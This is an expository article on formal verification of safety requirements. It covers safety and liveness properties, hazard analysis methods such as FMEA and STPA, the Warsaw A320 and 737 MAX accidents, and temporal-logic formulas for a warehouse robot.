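# Proving that a system never shows undesirable behaviours: how it is done and where it stops

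## What it means to prove that a system never does something

Formal verification is the use of mathematical proof to establish that a system behaves as its builders require. The system may be a program, a circuit, the controller of a vehicle or a group of robots. Often the requirement is that something never happens, for example that a program never writes outside its own memory or that robots never collide. The field grew out of work on programs that take an input, compute and stop. In 1967 the computer scientist Robert Floyd published a method for proving that such a program does stop, and that it can stop only with a right answer. Around 1975 several researchers, including Leslie Lamport, began to extend Floyd's method to programs whose parts run at the same time. Lamport's *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (2024) describes how the basic vocabulary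 of the subject came out of that work. Companies including Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle now use TLA+, a language Lamport designed for describing systems mathematically and checking the descriptions.

Proving that a system never does something means proving a claim about everything the system could do. The claim has an exact meaning only if there is an exact definition of what the system could do.

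### States, executions and models

A state is a snapshot of the system: one value for each of the quantities that describe it. An execution is one possible run, in the form of a sequence of states. Lamport (2025), in *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, illustrates both with Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor of two positive whole numbers. The algorithm keeps two variables, x and y, and subtracts the smaller from the larger until they are equal. Starting from 12 and 16, its execution is

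(12, 16) → (12, 4) → (8, 4) → (4, 4).

By convention, every execution is infinite. A program that stops is treated as repeating its last state forever, so definitions only need to cover infinite sequences.

Euclid's algorithm has only one execution for each pair of starting numbers, but most systems have many, because a user may press either of two buttons or two processors may finish in either order. The theory therefore represents a system as the set of all its executions. A property is also a set of executions, namely those that some requirement allows. The system satisfies the property if all its executions are in the property's set. A single execution outside that set, called a counterexample, refutes the claim that the system satisfies the property.

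A model defines these sets of executions, which nobody writes out. The model is a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings, and it usually specifies the possible starting states and, for every state, the states that may come next. The executions are all the sequences that obey this description. Every model has to leave things out. Lamport's example is a planet treated as a single point with a mass, a position and a momentum. People have used such models to plan the paths of spacecraft, but they are useless for forecasting the planet's weather. Hazards are states or behaviours that can lead to harm, and a proof cannot exclude a hazard that the model cannot represent. For example, no theorem about the point-mass planet can exclude a storm, because no state of that model contains one.

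### Two meanings of "safety"

Engineers and computer scientists both divide requirements into safety and liveness, but they draw the line in different places. Roughly, engineers use liveness to mean that a system shows desirable behaviours, and safety to mean that it doesn't show undesirable ones. A system can therefore be provably safe and still do the wrong thing. For example, a delivery robot might never hit anyone but take every parcel to the wrong house.

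The computer scientists' version began almost as informally. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, called a requirement a safety property if it states that something will not happen, and a liveness property if it states that something must happen. He borrowed the names from the theory of Petri nets, a diagrammatic notation for concurrent systems, where they mean something different. He made the definition of safety rigorous in 1984, and a year later Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, did the same for liveness. Their definitions turn on what an observer could know after watching only a finite beginning, or prefix, of an execution:

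- P is a **safety property** if every execution outside P has a finite prefix that no continuation can bring back into P.
- P is a **liveness property** if every finite prefix whatever has some continuation that lies in P.

Here α is a finite sequence of states, β is an infinite one, and αβ is α followed by β. A property P is a safety property if every execution σ not in P has a prefix α such that αβ ∉ P for all β. It is a liveness property if every α has some β such that αβ ∈ P.

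A violation of a safety property happens at an identifiable moment, and nothing that follows can undo it. The standard example is mutual exclusion, which allows only one process at a time to execute code designated as a critical section. The violation occurs as soon as a second process enters its critical section while another is still in one. Termination, by contrast, is a standard liveness property. However long a program has been running, it might still stop, so no finite observation shows that it never will.

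Safety in the formal sense differs from safety in the engineering sense, as two possible requirements for an emergency telephone line show. The first is that operators answer calls in order of arrival. Alpern and Schneider class first-come-first-served as a safety property, because answering a later caller while an earlier one waits is a definite, irreparable event. Yet few engineers would list a breach of that order as a hazard, and on an emergency line strict order might itself do harm. The second requirement is that every call eventually gets an answer. Alpern and Schneider class guaranteed service as a liveness property, although an engineer would put a caller whom nobody ever answers near the top of the list of undesirable behaviours. Setting a deadline for the answer would make this requirement a safety property in the formal sense too.

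A system that does nothing satisfies most safety properties, as Lamport claims. Hillel Wayne writes in his newsletter Computer Things that it satisfies all of them, but there are exceptions. "The alarm sounds within ten seconds of smoke" is formally a safety property, because the violation is complete once ten seconds have passed without an alarm, and an alarm that does nothing violates it. Wayne's remark is still a good guide to properties that only prohibit actions. A robot that never moves will never run into anything, and a proof of this is correct but useless to anyone who needs the robot to deliver a parcel.

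### How every property splits into safety and liveness

Many requirements are neither safety nor liveness properties. *A Lattice-Theoretic Characterization of Safety and Liveness* (Manolios and Trefler, 2003) uses small examples from Martin Rem, in which an execution is an infinite string of symbols. "The first symbol is *a*" is a safety property, and "there are infinitely many *a*'s" is a liveness property. "The first symbol is *a* and some later symbol is not" is neither. It is not a liveness property because once a string starts with *b*, no later symbols can make it meet the requirement. It is not a safety property because a string consisting only of *a*'s violates it, but at no particular point.

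That last requirement is a safety property and a liveness property joined by "and". Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. They used topology, where safety properties are the closed sets and liveness properties are the dense sets, but the argument doesn't require it.

Every property P is the intersection of a safety property C and a liveness property L. Let C be the set of executions whose finite prefixes each have some continuation in P. C is a safety property because any execution outside C has a prefix with no continuation in P, and every other execution with that prefix is outside C too. Let L be the set of executions that are in P or outside C. L is a liveness property because every finite prefix has a continuation in L. If the prefix has a continuation in P, that continuation is in L. If it has none, all its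 continuations are outside C and therefore in L. P is the intersection of C and L because both contain P, and the only other executions in L are outside C.

A small example from Lamport's book can be used to try this decomposition. Suppose P allows only executions in which a counter starts at 0, goes up by one at a time, and eventually stops for good. C adds only executions in which the counter goes up by one for ever, since each prefix of such an execution could still have ended in a stop. L then contains the executions that count properly and stop, plus all those in which the counter does something illegal. An engineer would more naturally write "the counter eventually stops" for the liveness half, which works equally well, so the decomposition is not unique.

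The theorem matters because the safety and liveness parts of a property call for different kinds of proof, not just because properties can be split. This connection rested on practical experience until *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) gave it a formal basis. The paper containing the theorem also shows that any property is the intersection of two liveness properties, provided the system has more than one state, but no one has much use for that split.

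Euclid's algorithm illustrates both safety and liveness. It repeatedly subtracts the smaller of two positive whole numbers, x and y, from the larger until they are equal. The safety property is that it can stop only with the right answer, the greatest common divisor of the starting numbers. Each subtraction leaves the common divisors of x and y unchanged, so their greatest common divisor is the same in every state. A statement like this, which is true in every state the system can reach, is called an invariant. When x and y are equal, their greatest common divisor is their common value, so the answer is right. The liveness property is that the algorithm eventually stops. Proving this requires a quantity that cannot keep falling forever. The sum x + y works because each subtraction lowers it and it is always a positive whole number. Proofs that a system never does something mostly use invariants.

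### Requirements that compare executions

"Every property" in the theorem means every set of executions, and some requirements cannot be expressed as a set of executions. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example of noninterference, a rule for systems that hold secrets, which requires that the commands of users with a high clearance have no effect on what users with a low clearance observe. One cannot tell whether an execution obeys this rule by inspecting it alone, because the answer depends on whether the system also has a matching execution, with the high-clearance users' commands removed, that looks the same to the low-clearance users.

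Requirements on averages can also be of this kind. A requirement that the mean response time in each execution be under a second is an ordinary property, but a requirement that the mean over all executions be under a second is not, because a slow execution is acceptable if enough of the others are fast. Clarkson and Schneider call requirements of this wider kind hyperproperties. A property is a set of permitted executions, whereas a hyperproperty is a set of permitted systems, each of which is itself a set of executions.

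The difference matters to anyone who verifies a design before filling in its details. Filling in details normally removes executions, because it fixes choices that the design left open. This can never break an ordinary property, because if all the executions are acceptable, so are any that remain, but it can break a hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1, or the value of a secret bit, with the choice left open. Both outputs are possible whatever the secret is, so the possible outputs do not depend on it. But a programmer could implement this design faithfully by always outputting the secret bit, which would leak the secret.

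The older methods can be made to work for some hyperproperties through self-composition, which treats two copies of the system, running side by side, as a single larger system. Suppose that two executions that start out looking alike to an outsider must continue to look alike. This becomes a requirement on each single execution of the combined system, and an invariant can establish it. Schneider, in *Verifying Hyperproperties with Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA)*, reports using self-composition for a larger class that includes the known hyperproperties expressing security conditions. In a list of undesirable behaviours, "reveals the patient's diagnosis" may therefore need quite different treatment from "drives off the platform", even though the two look like the same sort of entry.

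### Why a test cannot take the place of a proof

Testing a system produces one execution, or a few million. A collision in any of them disproves the claim that the system never collides, but tests without a collision leave the claim open for all the executions that nobody ran. Dijkstra concluded in *Structured programming* that testing can reveal errors but never establish their absence, and that a proof of correctness should therefore depend only on the text of the program.

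If a function has only finitely many possible inputs, testing them all proves that it is correct. Hillel Wayne notes in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* that Dijkstra himself discussed this exception. Even when the inputs are infinite, tests prove the function correct for the inputs tried. But both claims assume that the same input always leads to the same execution, which may not be true in a system with several parts running at once. Two processes that take twenty steps each can interleave those steps in about 138 billion orders. At a thousand runs a second, trying each order once would take more than four years, even if the tester could control the order, which is rarely possible. Lamport adds that a concurrent program may run correctly for years and then begin to fail often, because a small change in the hardware, the operating system or the other programs on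 the machine has produced orders of events that had never occurred before.

Testing is even less effective for liveness properties than for safety properties. A test can catch a violation of a safety property because the violation shows up in a finite stretch of execution, but no finite test can catch a violation of a liveness property, because whatever the tester is waiting for might happen just after the test ends.

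The proof about Euclid's algorithm avoids these problems because it doesn't list executions. It deals with a single arbitrary step, and its conclusion holds for infinitely many pairs of starting numbers. How much we can still learn from tests about how often a system fails is a separate, statistical question.

### The form every result takes

A proof shows only that, if its assumptions hold and the model is faithful, no execution of the system contains hazard h.

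Let M be the set of executions of the model, A the set of executions in which the assumptions about the surroundings hold, and P the set of executions in which h does not occur. The theorem is that every execution in both M and A is in P, or M ∩ A ⊆ P. Let R be the set of things the real system can do, expressed in the model's terms. To conclude that the real system never exhibits h, one needs the further claim that R ⊆ M ∩ A. Mathematics establishes the theorem, but the further claim is about the world, so the evidence for it has to come from measurement, inspection and engineering judgement.

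An algorithm by Michael Fischer, which Lamport analyses in the same book, shows how much a proof can depend on an assumption. Several processes share a resource that only one may use at a time, and a variable that is empty when the resource is free. A process waits until it finds the variable empty, writes its own name there, pauses, and reads the variable again. If its name is still there, it uses the resource; otherwise it starts over. When it has finished, it empties the variable.

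Without limits on timing, this fails. Processes p and q can both read the variable as empty. Then p writes its name, reads it back and goes ahead, after which the slower q writes its own name, reads it back and goes ahead as well. Suppose, however, that a process always writes within d seconds of reading the variable as empty, and always waits at least e seconds between writing and reading again, with d smaller than e. Since q read the variable as empty, it must have done so before p wrote. So q writes less than d seconds after p does, while p is still waiting, and p will find q's name and start over. With these time limits as assumptions, one can prove that no two processes ever use the resource at the same time. If the processor stalls for longer than d seconds between a process's reading and writing, both processes may go ahead. The theorem is still true, because it applies only when the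 time limits hold.

Faithfulness is harder to specify than an assumption about timing, which one can at least state and measure. Lamport holds that the accuracy of a model cannot be formally defined, since a model is accurate if it means what its authors want it to mean, and no formula captures what they want. But if a tool reports that two processes never enter their critical sections together, he recommends also checking whether any process can enter at all, because an error in the model that stops every process would make the result true for the wrong reason.

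The hazard h is also an input to the proof. It stands for a behaviour that somebody has already thought of and written down, so the list of hazards has to be made before the proof.

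## Listing the undesirable behaviours before any proof

In the engineering sense, "the system is safe" means that for every hazard h on a list H, no execution of the system contains h. Let P_h be the set of executions in which h does not occur. Proving the system safe then means proving

M ∩ A ⊆ P_h for every h in H,

where M is again the set of the model's executions and A the set of executions in which the assumptions about the surroundings hold. The proof covers every execution, but it takes H as given. Anyone who goes on to claim that the system will do no harm is adding a second statement, namely that nothing harmful is missing from H.

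No proof about the model can establish that second statement. A model specifies which states can follow which, but not in which of them somebody gets hurt. Suppose engineers have proved that none of the hazards on their list can occur, and a colleague then thinks of another one, k. Their theorems remain true and would have been the same if k had been on the list from the start, so nobody can detect the omission by studying the proofs. A tool may be able to decide in seconds whether k is possible, but only after somebody has thought of it.

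Tools sometimes help people think of hazards. A counterexample to one property may show an engineer another behaviour that should be on the list. But the engineer still has to recognise it as harmful, and no counterexample will show a behaviour that the model leaves out.

In *Towards the Application of Swarm Intelligence in Safety Critical Systems*, Winfield, Harper and Nembrini write that establishing safety begins with a hazard analysis, which has to identify all possible undesirable behaviours. Engineers have had structured procedures for this for decades. These procedures organise inspection and brainstorming, but none includes a test of whether the resulting list is complete.

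Winfield and colleagues trace undesirable behaviours to random hardware faults and to design errors. A random fault occurs when a part that used to work fails, such as when a brake wears out or a wire breaks. Better parts make such faults rarer, and spare parts make them less harmful. With a design error, every part does what its designers intended and the result is still wrong. Spares don't help, because two copies of the same program make the same mistake. A team that looks only for parts that might break will tend to overlook design errors.

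### Four ways to search

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, examines departures from what the designers intended. It is usually carried out by a leader and a team of five or six people from different disciplines. They go through the design item by item and combine each quantity or action with guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse", "early" and "late". For a vehicle, "speed" with "more" gives driving too fast, and "braking" with "late" gives stopping too late. The team then looks for the causes and consequences of each deviation that makes sense. A deviation can occur without any component failing, so HAZOP can expose design errors. It is weaker at finding intended behaviour that turns out to be harmful, because such behaviour is not a deviation.

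Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from a system's components. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, applied it to a car's collision avoidance system, which warns the driver of an obstacle and brakes if the driver does not react. The analyst divides the system into components, notes each one's purpose, and lists the ways it could fail, with causes and effects. Each failure is scored from 1 to 5 for severity, probability and difficulty of detection. The analyst ranks the failures by the product of these scores, then chooses countermeasures. A failure to switch from automatic to manual braking scored 5 × 4 × 4 = 80. An attacker posing as one of the car's sensors scored only 5 × 1 × 3 = 15 despite having the maximum severity, and Sulaman and colleagues warn that the product can be misleading. FMEA also considers only one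 cause at a time, so it is poorly suited to finding harm that occurs only when two things go wrong together.

Fault trees handle such combinations. Analysts start from one undesired event and repeatedly ask how it could come about, joining the answers with "and" and "or". Suppose a robot hits a person (T) if someone is in its path (P) and either the brake fails (B) or the laser scanner (L) and the bumper switch (S) both fail. Then

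T = P ∧ (B ∨ (L ∧ S)) = (P ∧ B) ∨ (P ∧ L ∧ S).

The two combinations on the right are the minimal cut sets, the smallest sets of events that are enough to cause T. A brake failure alone causes T, but a scanner failure alone does not. The analysts must identify T before they can draw the tree, so a fault tree explains a hazard already on the list and does not add new ones.

Engineers often use these methods together. King's College London's *Hazard Analysis* describes a version of FMEA that also ranks failures. It complements HAZOP in identifying hazards and supplies probabilities for fault trees.

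Nancy Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, treats safety as a matter of control. Leveson, in *STPA Handbook*, assumes that accidents can come from unsafe interactions between components even if none of them has failed. Analysts draw the system as a set of controllers, with the commands they give and the feedback they receive. For each command, they consider four ways in which it could lead to harm:

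- the controller does not give it when it is needed;
- the controller gives it when it is unsafe;
- the command comes too early, too late or out of order;
- the command stops too soon or goes on too long.

They then look for the causes of each unsafe command, for example a controller whose internal picture of the situation is out of date.

Leveson claims that STPA can identify "unknown unknowns" early in development. This is more plausible for causes than for hazards, because the goal of STPA, according to *STPA Primer* (Leveson, 2013), is to find scenarios that lead to "identified hazards". Analysts therefore have to name the top-level hazards before they begin.

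### A warehouse robot, analysed twice

An invented example shows how FMEA and STPA lead analysts to look at different things. A robot carries racks of goods to packing stations. It has a platform that lifts the rack and a laser scanner at ankle height that detects obstacles. A central computer, the dispatcher, sends it routes by radio. People sometimes enter the aisles to pick up fallen goods. They sign in at a gate, and the dispatcher closes the aisle to robots until they sign out.

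An FMEA of the robot might begin like this:

| Component | Failure | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Laser scanner | Detects nothing | Robot drives into a person |
| Brakes | Do not engage | Robot drives into a person |
| Platform | Drops suddenly | Rack falls over |
| Radio | Loses contact | Robot enters a closed aisle |
| Battery | Goes flat | Robot blocks an escape route |

Suppose the STPA team starts from two hazards, a robot that strikes or crushes a person and a rack that falls over. Its list might begin like this:

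| Command | How it becomes unsafe | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Not given when someone is in the way | Robot drives into a person |
| Stop | Given at full strength in a bend, with a tall load | Rack falls over |
| Stop | Ends too soon, when a person steps out of the scanner's view | Robot sets off and hits the person |
| Lower platform | Given while someone's foot is under the rack | Rack crushes the foot |
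| Close aisle | Does not reach the robot | Robot enters a closed aisle |
| Reopen aisle | Given too early, when one of two people has signed out | Robot hits the other person |

Both lists contain the robot that fails to stop for a person and the robot that enters a closed aisle. The hard stop in a bend, the early restart, the crushed foot and the second person in the aisle appear only under STPA, and all four can happen when every component works. The flat battery appears only under FMEA, because the STPA team's starting hazards did not include a blocked escape route. A fuller STPA would probably find the dropping platform while looking for causes. Neither list includes a worker who hurts his back hurrying to keep up with the robots, since no component fails and every command is correct.

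### How much two searches have in common

Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, had two teams examine the same London service for patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Each team had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. Both worked on the same day from the same diagram of the service's tasks, with the same facilitators. One team spent six hours, including lunch, on a healthcare version of FMEA called HFMEA. The other spent two hours on SWIFT, a form of brainstorming with prompts of the "what if" kind. The researchers then compared the two lists:

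| | SWIFT | HFMEA |
|---|---|---|
| Risks on the list | 61 | 72 |
| Fully matched on the other list | 17 | 16 |
| Partly matched | 11 | 14 |
| Not matched | 33 | 42 |

The mismatch extended to serious hazards. The HFMEA team gave 12 of the hazards it wanted to pursue the highest risk rating. None of these 12 had a full match on the SWIFT list, and seven had no match at all, including recording a wrong dose. Yet nine of the ten participants thought their workshop had identified the most serious hazards.

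The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many risks both teams missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next. If n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two catches and m is the number of fish in both, the version that Potts and colleagues used puts the total at

N ≈ (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1.

With n₁ = 61, n₂ = 72 and each partial match counted as half, m is about 23 and N is about 190. Together the teams listed about 110 different risks, so by this estimate about 80 were on neither list.

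The formula assumes that the teams searched independently and that all risks were equally easy to find. But some risks are more obvious than others, and if both teams find the obvious ones, the formula underestimates the total. Strict matching makes it overestimate the total, and the two researchers who compared the lists at first agreed only moderately on what counted as a match. The figure of 190 is therefore very uncertain, but the finding that most entries on each list had no full match does not depend on it.

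The method, the people and the time available all varied in the experiment, so it cannot show which of them made the difference. According to AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare research, a study by Shebl and colleagues had separate groups use the same method, FMEA, on the same process, and the groups did not reach similar conclusions about the possible failures or their severity. So at least some of the variation comes from the people.

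Two analyses of a car's collision avoidance system also produced lists with similar totals but different entries. Sulaman and colleagues counted 21 hazards from FMEA and 22 from STPA, 30 of them distinct. In their entry-by-entry comparison, both methods found 11 of the hazards, STPA alone found 11 and FMEA alone found 8. (Their diagram gives 9 for STPA alone, which contradicts the comparison.) They concluded that the methods deliver similar results, which is fair for the totals and the types of hazard but not for the individual entries. Since one analyst carried out the FMEA and another the STPA, the differences may again be due to the people. Neither analyst found a hazard involving human error. Sulaman and colleagues suggest this is because the system involves little human input, but its first function is to warn a driver, who might misunderstand the warning.

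*Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) covers 62 hazard analyses. For radiosurgery, which aims narrow beams at a small target, the FMEA lists ran from 99 to 409 possible failures. In one of these studies, three hospitals found 135, 104 and 146. Another team applied both methods to one system. FMEA produced 132 failures, and STPA produced 83 unsafe commands and 472 scenarios. These totals are a poor measure of completeness, because one team may list as a single entry what another splits into five.

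Several comparisons favour STPA. Teikari (2014), reviewing methods for nuclear plant control systems, reports that STPA has found faults in some systems that the older methods had missed. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* rates it above functional hazard analysis, in which engineers consider how each function of a system could go wrong. These results are reasons to include STPA among the methods, but they do not show that it finds everything.

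Some of the omissions at the warfarin service had a more easily corrected cause. The diagram both teams worked from covered only tasks under the service's own control. Earlier investigations and interviews had strongly indicated that the most serious risks arose when patients passed between this service and others, but both workshops largely missed these risks. Neither team mentioned hygiene or the safe handling of needles, although the service takes blood samples. The HFMEA team discussed patients' understanding of their treatment but set the subject aside because it did not fit the method's structure.

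Potts and colleagues recommend combining several methods with records of past incidents, and noting matters that seem out of scope instead of rejecting them. Someone judging a finished list will learn more from what the diagram left out and what the team set aside than from the number of entries.

### Warsaw, 1993: braking logic that worked as specified

After an airliner lands, panels on its wings called ground spoilers rise to reduce lift, and thrust reversers direct engine thrust forwards. Either could be disastrous in flight, so the designers of the Airbus A320 made both depend on conditions that were meant to hold only on the ground. Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives the conditions. Let C_L and C_R mean that the left and right main landing gear carry enough weight to compress their shock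 absorbers, at least 6,300 kilograms each, and let W_L and W_R mean that the wheels on each side are turning faster than 72 knots. The logic was

- spoilers may extend only if (C_L ∧ C_R) ∨ (W_L ∧ W_R);
- reversers may deploy only if C_L ∧ C_R.

On 14 September 1993 Lufthansa flight 2904 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain with a strong tailwind. The pilots had added about 20 knots to their approach speed because of reports of wind shear, and they were banking to the right against a crosswind. The right main gear touched the runway 770 metres from its start, and the left gear touched down nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The spoilers and reversers began to operate only then, and the crew could not override the conditions for activating them. The wheel brakes took effect about four seconds after the left gear touched down. The aircraft ran off the end of the 2,800-metre runway at 72 knots and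 hit an embankment 90 metres further on. Two of the 70 people on board died.

The aircraft at Warsaw was on the runway but could not use its braking devices, although the investigators found that it had been serviceable. A proof that the spoilers and reversers never operate unless their conditions hold would have been correct, even for this landing, but it would not have ruled out the opposite danger, that they fail to operate when they are needed.

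The official cause was the crew's decisions. They continued the landing although the tailwind was well above the permitted 10 knots and they could still have climbed away. The investigators said that design features limiting the use of the braking systems had also affected the crew's actions. They calculated that the aircraft would have needed about 310 metres more runway to stop. It had covered 755 metres between the first contact and the second, but earlier braking might not have saved it, because the wings were still carrying much of its weight. The investigators recommended that the manufacturer study an emergency way of using spoilers and reversers regardless of the conditions.

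### The 737 MAX: a hazard on the list, but underrated

A hazard can also be on the list and still get too little attention. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a function called MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down when a sensor showed the wings meeting the air at too steep an angle. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights the left sensor gave a false reading, about 20 degrees higher than the right one in the first accident and 59 degrees higher in the second. MCAS pushed the nose down, then pushed it down again five seconds after the pilots corrected it. In the first accident this happened more than 20 times in six minutes.

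Boeing's safety assessment listed the hazard of MCAS operating without cause up to the limit of its authority, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) by the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency. Boeing classed this hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", which meant that it could reduce control or add to the crew's workload. A hazard's class determines how strict the design requirements are.

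Boeing's engineers tested the hazard in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would and observing pilots' responses. They did not simulate the false sensor reading that could cause this movement, so the test pilots did not experience its other effects, which included a shaking control column and warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. In March 2016 Boeing revised MCAS and had pilots reassess the hazard in the simulator, but the hazard's classification stayed the same. Boeing assumed, in line with official guidance, that pilots would readily recognise the stabiliser's movement and counter it at once. The crews on the two accident flights, and on the flight before the first accident, responded in different ways that did not match this assumption.

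In the notation above, the pilots' prompt reaction belongs to A, the assumptions. A proof that the aircraft always recovers if pilots react as expected could have been correct, but it would not have applied to either accident. Each entry on the list should therefore name the hazard and state what could cause it, what else would happen at the same time, and what the analysts expect people to do about it. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2022), later identified several safety issues with the aircraft, including MCAS's use of a single sensor, its repeated commands and the extent of its authority over the stabiliser.

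### Can a proof do without the list?

Several methods avoid listing hazards. Each defines a set S of acceptable executions in some other way and proves M ∩ A ⊆ S. Concluding that the system does no harm still requires knowing that S contains no harmful execution. The same is true of a list of hazards, where S is the set of executions that contain none of the listed hazards. The approaches differ in how people define S, and so in the mistakes people are likely to make.

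One alternative is to specify everything the system may do and forbid the rest, including behaviours nobody thought of. If the warehouse robot may lower its platform only at marked stations, it cannot crush a foot in an aisle, even if nobody imagined that accident. But someone must still judge whether the permitted actions are harmless, since a person's foot may be under the rack at a station too. Forbidding an action can also do harm. The A320's rules allowed spoilers and reversers only under stated conditions, and when an A320 landed on a wet runway at Warsaw, those conditions blocked braking devices that the crew needed. This approach therefore suits systems for which doing nothing is safe.

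Another possibility is to prove generic properties, which have the same definition for many programs and so need no brainstorming for each one. Memory safety, for example, means roughly that a program never reads or writes memory it has no right to use. Proving it excludes a large class of crashes and attacks. It also protects other proofs about the program, because a stray write could change any variable on which they depend. But memory safety is generic because it refers to nothing outside the program, so a memory-safe program can still lower a rack onto someone's foot. The investigators' accounts of Warsaw and of MCAS describe systems that responded to their inputs as designed, and memory safety would not have changed those responses. Someone still has to judge which other properties the system needs.

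Engineers can also define the safe states and prove that the system never leaves them. For the warehouse robot, one might require that the distance d to the nearest person always exceed the distance the robot needs to stop:

d > vt + v²/(2b),

where v is its speed, t its reaction time and b its deceleration when braking. While the robot is moving, this condition excludes coming too close for any reason, including reasons that nobody listed. It would cover the second person in the aisle without anyone having to foresee the mistake at the gate. That is a real gain over a list of causes.

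Engineers now have to judge which quantities to use and what limits to set. A heavy rack or a wet floor reduces b, and the condition does not cover falling racks or blocked exits. Engineers must also define the safe state using things the system can measure. The A320's logic defined "on the ground" by the load on the landing gear and the speed of the wheels. At Warsaw, the aircraft did not meet that definition until nine seconds after its right wheels touched the runway.

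## Writing each hazard as a property that can be proved

No tool can prove "the robot must not hit a person" as it stands, because a model contains variables and numbers, not people and collisions. Someone has to restate the hazard as a formula about those variables. Engineers often use linear temporal logic (LTL), which is ordinary logic with a few added operators for time. Three of them cover most hazards:

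| Formula | Reading | True at a given moment if |
|---|---|---|
| G p | always p | p is true then and at every later moment |
| F p | eventually p | p is true then or at some later moment |
| X p | next p | p is true one step later |

In *Using Temporal Logic to Specify Emergent Behaviours in Swarm Robotic Systems*, Winfield, Sa and colleagues write the same operators as □, ◇ and ○. A system satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the start of every execution, so each formula defines a set of permitted executions, which is a property in the sense defined earlier. The order of the operators matters. G F charging means that a robot returns to its charger again and again, while F G charging means that it eventually stays there forever.

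### "The robot must not hit a person"

For the warehouse robot, the formula should be G ¬hit, but the model has no variable called "hit". The obvious stand-in is d, the distance between the robot and the nearest person. G(d > 0) then means that they never touch. This is too strict, because a person can walk into a parked robot and no controller can prevent that. The engineers might settle for

G(v > 0 → d > 0),

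where v is the robot's speed. A moving robot now never touches anyone, but a stationary one may lower a rack onto somebody's foot. And if the engineers measure d from the robot's body, a rack that sticks out can strike a person while d is still positive.

The robot has only its scanner's measurement m of the true distance d, so the engineers have to assume a limit on the error, |m − d| ≤ ε. For a good scanner ε may be a few centimetres, but the assumption also implies that the scanner detects everyone. Just before somebody steps out from between two racks, m may be wrong by metres even though the scanner is working perfectly.

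The engineers must also decide when the robot should brake. The stopping distance given earlier, vt + v²/(2b), treats people as standing still. (Here t is the robot's reaction time and b its deceleration.) If people may walk towards the robot at up to w metres per second, they cover another w(t + v/b) before it stops. The robot therefore has to start braking when m falls to

vt + v²/(2b) + w(t + v/b) + ε.

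A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared, needs 1.05 metres to stop. A person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.92 metres while it stops, and a scanner error of 5 centimetres brings the total to 3.02 metres. Nearly two-thirds of this distance comes from the assumed walking speed, w, which doesn't account for people who run. Raising w to include them would make the robot stop more often, and in a busy aisle it might hardly move.

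If u is the speed of the nearest person, the formula to prove is

G(|m − d| ≤ ε ∧ u ≤ w) → G(v > 0 → d > 0).

A reader who sees only the second half could easily take it for the original requirement.

In a published example, the formula left out more of the original requirement. Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, started from the requirement that a nuclear inspection robot keep a safe distance from obstacles, which they refined to say that the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres. Their formula, G(too_close → F stopped), requires only that the robot eventually stop, because their model checker could not express time limits, and they acknowledge the missing deadline. The version they proved is also about the control program's beliefs: if the program believes the robot is too close, it eventually believes the robot has stopped. The program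 adds the second belief itself, straight after sending the stop command, so the formula would hold even if the brakes had failed. The evidence that the robot physically stops comes from their laboratory tests, in which it stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the threshold.

### Deadlines

Suppose a robot loses contact with its swarm. "A lost robot eventually rejoins" is G(lost → F joined). This is a liveness property. With a limit of k steps it becomes

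G(lost → F≤k joined),

where F≤k q is short for q ∨ X q ∨ X X q and so on, up to k steps ahead. This is a safety property, like the earlier requirement that an alarm sound within ten seconds of smoke.

The version with a deadline is stronger, because any system that meets it also meets the version without one, but not the reverse. A robot that takes one step to return after its first loss, two after its second, and so on always returns, but no fixed k is large enough to cover every return.

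Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, traces the shift towards safety to an unstated assumption that time keeps passing. A model that counts steps guarantees this, since its executions are infinite. In a model with a clock, the time might advance by half a second, then a quarter, then an eighth, and never reach a deadline one second away. Such an execution breaks no deadline, so engineers have to exclude it explicitly.

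A deadline suits any hazard that gets worse with waiting. A proof that the brakes eventually engage is of little use if they may engage after the collision. The deadline should come from the hazard analysis, for example from how long a lost robot's battery lasts. A limit of k steps is a time limit only if each step has a maximum duration. "Eventually" is better when no reliable limit exists. If radio interference can last for any length of time, no deadline for rejoining can be guaranteed, but it may still be possible to prove that the robot rejoins if the interference ends. "Eventually" is also useful early in a design, before anyone knows how fast the parts will be, for finding robots that get stuck forever.

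A deadline starts counting only when the trigger in the formula occurs. *Bounded Response*, a description of this pattern for people who write requirements, gives the example of a machine that must inform its user within 11 time units of starting to assume a malfunction. If a malfunction occurs but the machine never detects it, the machine can stay silent and still satisfy the formula.

### How formulas go wrong, and how to notice

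A formula of the form "whenever p, then q" is vacuously true if p never happens. *Vacuity Detection in Temporal Model Checking* uses the example "every request is eventually followed by a grant", which holds in any system where nobody ever makes a request. Researchers at IBM's laboratory in Haifa reported in 1997 that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment.

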